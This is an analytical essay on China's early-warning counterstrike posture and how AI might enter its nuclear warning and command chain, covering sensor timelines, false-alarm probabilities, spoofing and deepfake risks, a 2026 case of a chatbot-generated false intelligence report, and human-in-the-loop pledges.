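Nearly all the specific information about the posture comes from the United States. In its 2024 report, the U.S. Department of Defense said the PLA was working to implement early-warning counterstrike this decade and probably wanted at least part of its force, especially the new silo units, on that posture. In 2025, the Department added that China had "probably made progress" and would keep refining and practising the capability for the rest of the decade. Together, the two reports offer five kinds of evidence.

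China probably launched two of its five early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They belong to the TJS series, also called Huoyan-1. They probably carry infrared sensors to detect a rocket's heat from geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch one region continuously.

China has several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away. The Pentagon thinks they can probably corroborate an alert from the satellites. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system.

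**Exercises.** Since 2017 the Rocket Force has practised receiving warning of a nuclear strike and launching in response.

In September 2023 China fired two intercontinental missiles in quick succession from training silos, and in December 2024 it fired several from a training centre. A force that must launch its missiles before their silos are hit needs to be able to fire many of them quickly.

The Pentagon thinks China has loaded DF-31-class missiles into at least 100 of its new silos. These missiles burn solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch.

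Outsiders can check the radars most easily. In 2019 Cunningham listed three, in Heilongjiang, Fujian and Xinjiang. Chinese media have since shown a large warning radar without giving its location. According to the EurAsian Times, the Taiwanese analyst Joseph Wen identified the site as Jiamusi, in Heilongjiang. The coverage also showed an officer of the PLA's Aerospace Force promising to respond "immediately" to any threat. The officer was saying that the radar gives warning, but did not say that China would launch nuclear missiles in response.

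The silos are harder to check, and commercial satellite images have not confirmed the Pentagon's count. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. He also notes that the December 2024 launches received very little public reporting.

The American case is weakest on warheads, because a missile in a silo can't take part in a nuclear counterstrike if its warhead is in a depot. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 Chinese warheads may have been on missiles in January 2026, and some of those would be on submarines. If this estimate and the estimate of loaded silos are both right, most of the loaded silos hold missiles without nuclear warheads. China may plan to fit the warheads in a crisis and adopt launch on warning only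 then. The Rocket Force already rotates some battalions through "high alert duty", ready to launch quickly, while others keep launchers, missiles and warheads apart.

According to the Pentagon's 2024 report, PLA writings suggest that "multiple manned C2 organs", meaning command posts with people in them, take part between the warning and the launch. This is the best public evidence that the PLA does not intend to connect its sensors directly to its missiles. It does not show how much judgment the people in those command posts would leave to software.

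### Where AI would enter

Chinese researchers have published papers on most of the steps from detecting a missile's flame by satellite to giving a commander an assessment. The Jamestown Foundation collected many of these papers, most of them by PLA-affiliated authors. The papers do not describe equipment in service, and some of their methods are ordinary signal processing rather than AI.

**Detecting a launch.** A rising missile appears as a small, hot spot in an infrared satellite's images, and other heat sources or reflected sunlight can look much like it. In 2019, Li Wenjie and colleagues, several of them at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, studied what causes these false signals, and in 2020 they reviewed ways to suppress them. A classifier trained on examples of missiles and false signals could help tell them apart.

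In 2021 Liu Hongliang and two co-authors proposed tracking targets by combining several radar or sensor scans inside a "prediction gate", the area where a target should appear next. Repeated detections there suggest a real missile, because random noise mostly does not recur in the gate. Aircraft are harder to track because they don't follow a predictable arc. A Chinese commentator admitted in 2024 that human analysts cannot keep up with the growing number of satellite images in which a stealth aircraft might appear. That is a good argument for automation, though the Jamestown Foundation thinks the PLA wants to track aircraft and cruise missiles for air defence, not to trigger a nuclear launch.

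In 2017 and 2018, Li Changxi, Lin Han and colleagues used a neural network to combine measurements from several sensors and recognise ballistic missile targets. Some of this work is probably meant for missile defence, where recognition usually means telling the real warhead from decoys and debris so that an interceptor hits the right object. Decoys matter less for a counterstrike, because a missile that releases them is still part of an attack, and leaders would need an accurate warhead count mainly to judge the attack's size.

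The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese expert who argued in the *Global Times* in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight has a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that this might push a country to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. The foundation cites no solution to this problem. AI could only guess the warhead type from indirect signs such as the launch site, the type of missile and the number fired.

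It is easy to guess that an incoming American land-based intercontinental missile is nuclear, since all of them carry nuclear warheads. The guess would be much harder if the United States fielded a conventional weapon of similar range. The 2013 textbook warns of an American plan for "rapid global strike" that could hit China's nuclear missiles with conventional warheads. It allows an early launch only in response to nuclear missiles, and software could help least in showing that the incoming missiles were nuclear.

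**Fusing satellite and radar data.** Xue Guibin and colleagues, from units at the PLA's Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a recognition system that combines several sensors to make detection faster and more automatic. Fusion can reduce the effect of an error in any one sensor, and the system can keep working if one fails. A June 2025 Jamestown Foundation article describes an argument by Chinese policy authors that commanders may be overwhelmed by information in a crisis. They argue that AI could screen it quickly and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. Other Chinese authors in the same article doubt that the models would be reliable or safe from deception.

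Fusion can also hide disagreement between sensors. The US military requires dual phenomenology, meaning that two different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radars, must each indicate an attack before the United States would launch in response. This check works because the two can disagree. A fused system may produce a single assessment with a single confidence level, and the officer reading it may not be able to tell whether the radar detected anything.

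Analysts disagree about whether China has such a rule. The Jamestown Foundation thinks it probably does not, because Chinese researchers emphasise speed and fusion and the foundation found little discussion of political or regulatory safeguards. Korda takes the Pentagon's remark about radars corroborating satellite alerts as a sign that China is developing a system that works much like the American and Russian ones.

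The two judgments differ little. The Pentagon describes what the radars can do, and the Jamestown Foundation accepts that China has the equipment for two independent checks. Neither has seen the rules that determine whether leaders must wait for both. Those rules would be secret, so their absence from Chinese journals is weak evidence. The Jamestown Foundation suggests it could be persuaded by findings such as research on separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or evidence that officers check the fused verdicts and treat them only as advice.

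### Thirty minutes

An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in its 2025 report that Chinese warning satellites can "reportedly" detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre "within three to four minutes". The report does not make clear whether those minutes run from launch or from detection. It also gives no times for the later steps, so the rest of this timeline rests on assumptions.

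| Step | Minutes after the enemy's launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 1.5 | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 3 to 4, or 4.5 to 5.5 if counted from detection | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Radar confirms the attack | About 19 | Assumes a radar near the target with a range of 4,000 km |
| Last moment to order a launch | 25 | Assumes five minutes for the two steps below |
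| Order reaches the launch crews | 27 | Assumption |
| Missiles have left the silos and are clear | 30 | Assumption |

The radar figure assumes that a missile covers 11,000 kilometres in 30 minutes, an average of about 370 kilometres a minute. A radar near the target that detects the missile 4,000 kilometres away would therefore do so about 11 minutes before impact. A radar closer to the missile's path could detect it earlier.

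If leaders act on the satellite alert alone, they have between 19.5 and 22 minutes. If they wait for radar, they have about six minutes after it confirms the attack, though officers can use the wait to find Xi, brief him and prepare the order. If transmission and launch took ten minutes instead of five, leaders who waited for radar would have about one minute. A missile from a submarine closer to China might need only 15 minutes to arrive, in which case even leaders who acted on the satellite alert would have only 4.5 to 7 minutes.

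People must judge the warning, reach the leadership and make a decision, all within that window. According to Cunningham's source, the Politburo Standing Committee must also authorise nuclear use. If so, consulting its members would have to fit into the same few minutes.

AI could shorten some steps much more than others. Better software might save some of the 90 seconds before detection, but most of that time is probably unavoidable because the missile has to rise and burn long enough for the satellite to recognise it. AI could save more time between detection and alert, though at most the 1.5 to 4 minutes that this step takes, depending on how one reads the Pentagon's wording. It can't make a radar detect missiles beyond the horizon. The missile force already sends its orders through an automated network, and the machinery determines how long it takes to open a silo and fire the missile.

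Leaders could gain much more time, roughly 13 to 16 minutes, only if they stopped waiting for the radar. The Jamestown Foundation fears a similar outcome, in which operators under pressure accept one confident, fused assessment instead of two separate confirmations. In the first 19 minutes of this timeline, however, there would be no radar data on the missile to fuse, so the confident assessment would be based on satellite data alone.

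## False alarms, deception and shorter decision time

Chinese authors disagree about whether AI would make nuclear warnings more trustworthy. Supporters expect software to filter out errors and give leaders more time to decide, while critics expect it to introduce new kinds of error, create weaknesses an enemy could exploit and shorten decision time. Some make both arguments. Most of these Chinese authors wrote in technical or international relations journals between 2019 and 2022, and Su and Yuan translated many of the key passages.

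### The case that AI makes warning safer

A 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* (情报杂志), summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, gives the fullest version of the supporters' argument that software could screen warning data for overloaded officers. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin had made part of this case in a missile technology journal in 2020, writing that AI could cross-check intelligence data and so identify a nuclear attack faster and more accurately. Han Hongtao made the same point more cautiously in 2022, writing that machine learning "may" help the military recognise attacks that are under way or might be. Han also observed that the main nuclear powers had not yet openly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems, so he was describing what the technology might do. Neither the 2020 passage nor Han's gives a test result or an error rate.

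Recognising attacks and rejecting false warnings are different abilities. Engineers can make almost any detector catch more attacks by making it react to weaker signals, but it will then also raise more false alarms. Wu Xiaolong's and Han's passages are about recognising attacks. Only the *Journal of Intelligence* article, as the Jamestown Foundation describes it, says that AI will also improve the rejection of false warnings.

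In June 2021 that journal also published one of the sharpest Chinese criticisms, in which Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing wrote that "intelligent" early warning makes false alarms hard to stop and greatly raises the risk of misjudgment. This may be the article the Jamestown Foundation cites, since Jamestown identifies its source only by journal and year. Chen, Ge and Song nevertheless called AI-assisted collection and processing of nuclear intelligence the only way (必由之路) for major nuclear powers to innovate in this work, and they did not conclude that states should keep AI out.

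### How much a better filter would help

In 2022 Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting wrote that an intelligentized command system could express every possible outcome of a battle as a probability. In early warning, leaders most need to know the probability that an alarm signals a real attack. This depends on the quality of the sensor and on how common attacks are (the base rate).

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a nuclear attack is under way at a given moment. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the moments without one. In a million moments, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

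The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

If leaders had a second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, they could act only when both reported an attack. Both would report 98 of the 100 real attacks. They would give a false alarm at the same time only about once in the million, so the chance that a double alarm is real would rise to about 99%.

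| Case | Real attacks reported, per million moments | False alarms, per million moments | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, with software that removes nine in ten false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors that both report an attack | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| The same two sensors, plus a deception that fools both once in 10,000 moments | 98 | 101 | 49% |
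| The same two sensors, plus a deception that fools both once in 1,000 moments | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |
| One sensor in a crisis, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Software that removed nine in ten false alarms would be a great technical success, but leaders would still face even odds that a warning was real. The software would have to cut false alarms about a thousandfold to match the second sensor. Filtering therefore helps, as its supporters argue, but far less than an independent check.

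Waiting for the second sensor, the radar, uses up most of the time before impact in the earlier timeline. Requiring both sensors also doubles the share of real attacks they miss, from about 1% to 2%. The higher miss rate would trouble planners who fear missing an attack more than a false alarm, as Kania thought Chinese strategists did, but it matters much less to a country that can retaliate after the warheads have landed.

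The gain depends on the two sensors making independent mistakes, so a deception that fools both, or a fault they share, can eliminate it. For example, if one AI model interprets both the infrared images and the radar tracks, a flaw in the model can produce two false alarms that seem to confirm each other.

### Scarce data and unexplained errors

Machine learning models learn from examples, and there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack on China. An unnamed Chinese observer cited by the Jamestown Foundation argues that good training data are especially scarce in the nuclear field, so models will give unreliable results and could cause failures in sensitive systems.

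Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin gave a more detailed version in 2022, though about military command in general. They wrote that data are scarce and lack labels showing which judgment was correct. They also wrote that AI was far worse than people at judging whether a situation is genuine when information is incomplete, and that threat-assessment algorithms had not yet been tested on real combat data. A year earlier, Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan had described the most relevant error for early warning, writing that AI may confuse a threat with a system malfunction.

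As a remedy, Zhao and his co-authors wanted the military to draw on civilian resources and use online war games to generate large amounts of training data. Wang Fengchun was more optimistic in 2021, expecting an intelligent command system to learn from a few events, or even one.

The objection is weaker for some tasks than for others. Countries regularly launch rockets to test missiles and put satellites into orbit, so engineers have real examples of how a rising rocket looks to an infrared sensor, but none of a large nuclear attack with jamming, damaged sensors and many launches at once. War games can only supply their designers' guesses about how an enemy would attack.

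Simulated data can also lead the software to overstate the chance of an attack. Designers may train it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, because it learns little from data in which attacks almost never occur. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the software will start from a 50% chance of attack before it processes any evidence. With the sensor in the example above, it would then put the chance that an alarm is real at 99.9%, when the true chance is 9%.

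Wu Xiaolong, Shi and Xia expected AI to identify attacks more accurately, but they also wrote that its errors are hard to predict and that it often can't explain its output. They argued that nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, and that people would be unlikely to believe an instruction if the system didn't explain it.

Officers might ignore an alarm that the software doesn't explain, which differs from the usual fear that people will trust a machine too much. The software would then do little harm, but it would also do no good, and officers might ignore a correct warning. Designers can partly address this by showing what each sensor detected next to the software's conclusion. Officers could then at least see whether the satellite and the radar agree, though they still wouldn't know how the model reached its conclusion.

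### Spoofing, poisoned data and deepfakes

AI models give an enemy a new target for deception. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, a July 2021 article in *PLA Daily* describes an adversary working out how a model weighs information, then revealing or hiding things so that the model draws the wrong conclusion. The foundation calls this data poisoning, but it is closer to spoofing, in which an enemy feeds false signals to a working system, because it doesn't require access to the model's training data.

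A passage that Su and Yuan quote, apparently from Chen Xi, Ge and Song, describes two kinds of deception. Adversaries may hide their mobile missile launchers or change the launchers' design to fool surveillance software. They or third parties may also "contaminate" the training data so that the software later misclassifies what it detects. According to the passage, the warnings of such a system are often hard to check in the real world.

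Deliberate false alarms are probably rarer than accidental ones. A country that made Chinese leaders believe they were under nuclear attack would risk Chinese retaliation. The United States would have much more reason to hide a real launch than to fake one, and hiding one would cause a missed attack, not a false alarm. A third party that wanted the two countries to fight would have a reason to fake an attack, but it would need access that few outsiders could get. Even so, in the example above, a deception that fooled both sensors only as often as real attacks occur would cut the reliability of a double alarm from 99% to 49%.

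Chinese authors also expect AI to help against deception. The PLA analysts Wen Lihao and Long Kun wrote in 2020 that it could make nuclear delivery systems better at resisting jamming and spoofing. They were describing missiles on the way to a target, and applying the claim to warning sensors would need separate evidence. Using different types of sensor is a more dependable defence, since a trick that produces a convincing heat source won't necessarily produce a convincing radar track.

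Deepfakes, which are fake recordings made with AI, could cause a false alarm even if nobody tampers with a sensor. In an October 2021 article in a Chinese information security journal, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology described a scenario in which someone fakes video or audio of senior civilian or military leaders and leaks it to another country's intelligence service. They feared this could lead to misperception and strategic misjudgment in a crisis.

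The last row of the table shows how this could work. Suppose a fake recording of an American order to prepare a strike convinced Chinese leaders that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The same alarm from the same sensor would then seem to show a 91% chance that an attack was under way, although the true figure would still be about 9% if nothing else had changed. A forgery could therefore cause leaders to misread even excellent sensors.

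Deepfakes can also make leaders doubt genuine information. Defense One (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He was talking about operations and deterrence in general, but in a nuclear crisis the same doubt could extend to a real message from the other side that a launch was an accident or a test. A hotline reduces this risk only if both governments can be sure who is speaking on it.

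### Attacks on the warning network

The researchers from the National University of Defense Technology also argued that AI-enabled cyberattacks could push a country towards using nuclear weapons. Such attacks could "paralyze" (瘫痪) nuclear weapon systems very quickly, leaving the victim little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and identify the attacker. Leaders who feared losing their forces or communications would feel pressure to use the weapons while they still could, especially if the country was ready to launch on warning.

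Other Chinese writing that the Jamestown Foundation reviews describes how AI would help attackers. Software agents could search large systems for weaknesses, and malware could rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Third parties and terrorists might use "smart intrusions" (智能入侵) to turn nuclear-armed states against each other. A 2020 text from a Chinese centre for Canadian studies cites the cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme under Presidents Bush and Obama as a precedent. Experts see it as a sign of what China might face.

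The argument is weakest where it moves from a broken network to a nuclear launch. If warning systems fail, leaders don't know whether the cause is a fault, an intrusion or the start of an attack. They can wait to find out if their country plans to ride out an attack, but not for long if it plans to launch before impact. The paper reflects this difference by singling out launch on warning.

Several Chinese authors point out that AI would also help defenders, who can use it to search their own networks for flaws and intruders. Han Hongtao wrote that AI could protect nuclear command from hacking and jamming, and even produce networks that repair themselves. Luo Xi, writing in 2019, saw effects on both sides and described a "new trinity" (新三位一体) of AI, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Some authors expect a race in which each country looks for flaws in the other's nuclear systems while repairing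 its own.

Luo thought the more technologically advanced countries would gain a large first-strike advantage from this. Such a race is also unusually difficult in nuclear command, because an attacker needs only one useful flaw and a defender can never be sure of having found them all. Analysts in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommended more backup systems, defences designed for each facility, and a network structure that is harder for outsiders to predict or map. Backups would have to differ from the main system to be of much use, since an identical copy would have the same flaws.

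*PLA Daily*'s July 2021 piece describes a physical version of the threat, in which swarms of drones attack early-warning systems as well as missiles. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies*, probably the one by Jia Zifang and Wang Dong that Su and Yuan quote, argues that drones with conventional explosives would do little damage to hardened silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. This argument is weaker for sensors than for silos. A large radar is fixed and exposed, so an attacker could disable it with far less explosive than it would take to destroy a missile underground.

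Luo also suggested that nuclear states commit not to use autonomous weapons against each other's nuclear infrastructure. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun proposed similar agreements in 2021. Chinese writers had therefore been discussing the idea for several years when Jiang Tianjiao and Sisson proposed a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command in September 2026. None of these proposals includes a way to check whether an intruder in a network was a person or a program.

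### Less time, and more deference to machines

Unlike the supporters, Cai and Dai wrote that using AI for intelligence and surveillance in a crisis could shorten the time for decisions, increase tension and lead to unintended escalation. Both views can be right. Faster analysis alerts leaders earlier and so, in principle, gives them more time to think. But if each government expects the other to act faster, it may use that time to prepare its own launch instead of checking the alarm.

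Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng's CISS report makes a broader argument about pressure on leaders. Saalman dates the report to 2018 and Su and Yuan to 2019. From the premise, mentioned earlier, that AI need only make retaliation less credible to unsettle both sides, it goes on as follows:

1. Leaders who doubt that their forces will survive must decide in very little time, so they feel more pressure to strike first.
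2. They may also build more dangerous weapons to make up for the weakness.
3. The resulting arms race pushes countries into deploying AI systems that aren't safe.

The last step, the most relevant to early warning, implies that a government could understand every technical objection to AI in warning systems and still install it too early for fear that a rival was ahead. Zhang Dongdong added to the first step in 2022, arguing that machine learning could let a country disarm another's nuclear forces with conventional weapons and so weaken confidence in a second strike. Chinese leaders who believed this would have less reason to wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning.

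Jia and Wang (2020) and Cai and Dai (2022) disagreed, arguing that AI won't fundamentally change the ability of the major powers' nuclear weapons to survive an attack and get through missile defences. Cai and Dai concluded that no major power therefore has a motive to strike first. This is a strong reply to concerns about false alarms and shorter decision time, because leaders who expect enough of their missiles to survive can wait to confirm a warning before deciding whether to launch.

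It is also an argument against the early-warning counterstrike posture, because a country that prepares to launch before impact loses much of the protection that waiting provides.

Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's CIIS, argued in an April 2025 article in *The Paper*, a Shanghai news outlet, that AI in nuclear command, control and communications would raise the risk of nuclear escalation in several ways. The Jamestown Foundation discusses his article in connection with miscalculation, vulnerable systems and unintended escalation. Zhang was not speaking for the ministry, but he evidently thought the risk went well beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, to which Xi and Biden had limited their statement five months earlier.

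Time pressure is worse if officers also defer to the machine. Chen Xi and his co-authors come closest to this worry when they write that people will find it hard to intervene against false alarms. They also warn that increasingly autonomous intelligence work could "bite back" (反噬) at the warning system it serves. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* states more directly a similar concern that AI across the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their view of events. It extends the concern to conventional sensors and platforms outside the nuclear system.

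Deference and the distrust that Wu Xiaolong described could both occur in the same command post. In peacetime, a warning system usually reports, correctly, that there is no attack. Officers might come to trust it after years of this, although that record would be very little evidence of how it performs in an attack. Officers who had seen several false alarms might instead stop believing it. Training can correct either tendency, but only if commanders know which one their officers have.

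According to Su and Yuan, Chinese experts and some PLA officers broadly agree that AI should only assist command at the strategic level and that people should make the final decision. This does not address the risk that people will defer to the machine, which arises when they make the final decision but the machine supplies the reasons for it.

Long Kun and Xu Nengwu went much further in 2022, calling for the nuclear powers to sign agreements that would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control systems altogether. Long is apparently the same analyst who had listed the technology's possible benefits with Wen two years earlier. Su and Yuan list avoiding AI in nuclear command among the approaches that "China" has suggested to other powers, but the passage they quote in support is from Long and Xu's journal article. The Chinese government has not publicly proposed such a ban, and Sun Chenghao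 of CISS has since called one unrealistic.

### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

In the spring of 2026, an AI error nearly led to a confrontation between American forces and a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the case on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

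*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, retells CNN's account, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to merge public information with classified intercepts about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a report for the military.

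American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a passage from CNN in which two of its four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

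All four sources were anonymous, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Boarding a ship need not lead to war, but armed Americans on a Chinese vessel could have started a dangerous crisis.

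The case did not involve a warning of a missile attack, but it is a real error that illustrates several of the Chinese authors' worries. The analyst had two kinds of source, and one should have helped correct the other, but the same chatbot combined them. The result looked like an ordinary intelligence report, and the people planning the operation learned how the analyst had made it only at the last moment. Human checking did work in the end, partly because a ship moves slowly and officials had time to go back to the evidence, whereas officers with a missile warning would have only minutes.

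If the false report had been about American preparations for a nuclear strike and had reached Chinese leaders, it would have made the next nuclear warning look far more credible, like the fake recording in the earlier example.

The Chinese response came mainly from the press and academics. Within a day, the Chinese-language *Global Times* (环球时报) published *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), roughly "CNN reveals: misled by AI, the US military nearly stormed a Chinese ship". The newspaper reported that people familiar with American military AI suspected the chatbot was a commercial model under another name. It also repeated CNN's point that American agencies use different models without a common standard for accuracy and safety. According to Feng, CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

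环球时报 added that many Chinese social media users thought the Americans were blaming AI for old weaknesses in their intelligence work. They pointed to the false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion and to the mistaken bombing of the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. They have a point, because the analyst chose to believe the chatbot and others chose to act on the report. But the software also created a new problem by making it easy for one person to turn a wrong guess into a professional-looking document.

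Two Chinese experts discussed the case with the English-language *Global Times*. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI appeals to the US military because it speeds up analysis and decisions, but that putting speed before verification is dangerous. He called cooperation between China and the United States on AI safety a practical need for managing crises. He said neither side would have to share algorithms, military models or sensitive data, because the priority was to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

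Tian's advice is much the same as the rule that two sensors must agree, and it has the same limitation. Several sources help little if one model has read and summarised them all. Feng does not quote either expert on whether Chinese intelligence officers might make the same mistake, although the PLA wants to use AI for many of the same tasks.

The Chinese government appears to have made no official statement about the ship. Washington announced the new channel for AI incidents four days after the *Global Times* interviews, but no public evidence connects the two. The case shows how hard it would be to decide when to use such a channel. The Americans found the error before anybody had boarded, so they had little reason to tell Beijing. If they had found it ten minutes later, with troops already on the deck, they would have had to persuade Chinese officials almost at once that a chatbot was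 the cause.

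## AI below the launch decision: assessment, targeting and planning

The pledge that Xi and Biden made in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out assessment, targeting and planning beforehand, and sending and carrying out the order afterwards. The United States, Britain and France have made a wider pledge that also covers "informing" and "executing" the decision, but Chinese officials have not matched it. Chinese specialists have written about AI in most of these tasks, though often in general terms or with conventional war in mind.

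### How software can shape a decision it does not make

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, describes decision-support systems that nuclear states might use to process signals and suggest courses of action and targets. A leader would still choose among the plans presented, but the software could affect the result by leaving some out.

Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, gave some American examples in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview. In a large nuclear war, AI could advise the president that some targets matter less to the political objective or have already been destroyed by other weapons. Vaddi doubts that people could keep track of all this while the president decided minute by minute. The president could not check the AI's advice in that time either.

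Software could also do much of the work after the launch decision. Vaddi imagines a president approving one whole option, with autonomous weapons already in the region then attacking their targets without further approval. He says no American nuclear delivery system can do this now, but in 30 years people might see benefits in it. The Lima pledge would allow a Chinese leader to approve such a plan.

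Three weeks after Lima, Saltini and Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that stopping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. They recommended using event trees, a method from nuclear power plant regulation that traces an accident through each safeguard that has to fail. In their example, software produces false signs of an attack. Other systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If neither happens, the false data becomes the basis of a recommendation to strike.

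Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that software reports a false threat once a year and that back-up systems miss 1 in 100 of these errors. Operators miss 1 in 100 of the errors that reach them, and leaders approve 1 in 10 of the strikes that the system recommends on false data. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is then:

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If the government replaces the operators with a program that passes everything on, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Leaders make the decision in both cases, so the Lima pledge permits both. Saltini and Pan would prefer governments to agree on a maximum risk, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Even the safer arrangement in this example would exceed that limit a hundredfold. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to measure such risks with confidence. The hardest number to estimate would be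 how often leaders would approve a mistaken recommendation, and their decision is the only safeguard that the Lima pledge protects.

Saltini provides limited evidence on how people treat such advice, from two crisis exercises with experts from all five recognised nuclear powers, including China. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI, even for analysing data. Trust in AI's advice seemed to depend on whether it matched what a person already believed, so a leader inclined to escalate might find a recommendation to do so more convincing. Younger participants were readier to trust AI. These findings are impressions from a workshop, reported without figures, and leaders in a real crisis may act differently from experts in an exercise. But they suggest that the human decision is a weaker safeguard when the software recommends what the leader already favours.

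### "Informing and executing"

In 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers promise that only humans could authorise nuclear use, which is roughly what Xi accepted in 2024. The United States, Britain and France went further in August 2022, in a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

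In October 2022 the Biden administration included a similar sentence in its Nuclear Posture Review, a formal public statement of American nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same range of actions, covering presidential decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

| Text | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
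| Joint paper by the US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Critical actions | Yes | Critical actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Critical actions | Yes | Critical actions |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Not mentioned | By implication | Requires "positive human actions" |
| Xi–Biden statement, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US report to the treaty review conference, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

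A government that let software report an incoming attack directly to its leadership, without any officer examining the report, would break the American pledge but not the Chinese one.

The wider wording also has gaps, because the three governments did not define which actions are "critical". Each can therefore decide that what a particular program does isn't critical. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states in general have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop is about weapons and requires an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. A program that filters radar data doesn't attack targets, so it is unclear what the person in its loop must do.

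The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) recommends that nuclear powers keep their early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and that a person translate the output of the warning systems for the authorisation systems. A software error in the warning systems could then reach the authorisation systems only if a person passed it on.

American officials never meant to keep AI out of nuclear command. Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" is a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy. He thinks AI has to be used throughout the system and expects it to be especially useful for warning. When he suggested in 2021 that the government rule out AI for the nuclear decision itself, Pentagon officials found the idea strange because they could not see why anybody would use AI that way.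 By his account, the sentence got into the review almost because they had bigger concerns. They may have accepted it partly because they thought they were giving up nothing.

Vaddi calls the Lima sentence "much simpler, less expansive" than the American one. Washington had worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from Beijing. He counts it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' readouts, but wouldn't call it an agreement. Neither government has published the drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese refused the longer wording or the Americans never proposed it.

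The American pledge still stands in late 2026, in slightly different words, though its survival was not certain. In March, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that the administration would not conduct a formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. He also praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, which predates the human-in-the-loop sentence. But in May the administration told the treaty review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use.

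The new version omits "all actions critical to". This could widen the pledge, because it no longer covers only critical actions. It could also weaken it, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The phrase "in all cases" does not settle which reading is right, because it was already in the 2022 sentence. The wording may change again, as the Pentagon is now running a less formal "nuclear strategy review", described in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

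### Chinese writing on nuclear tasks

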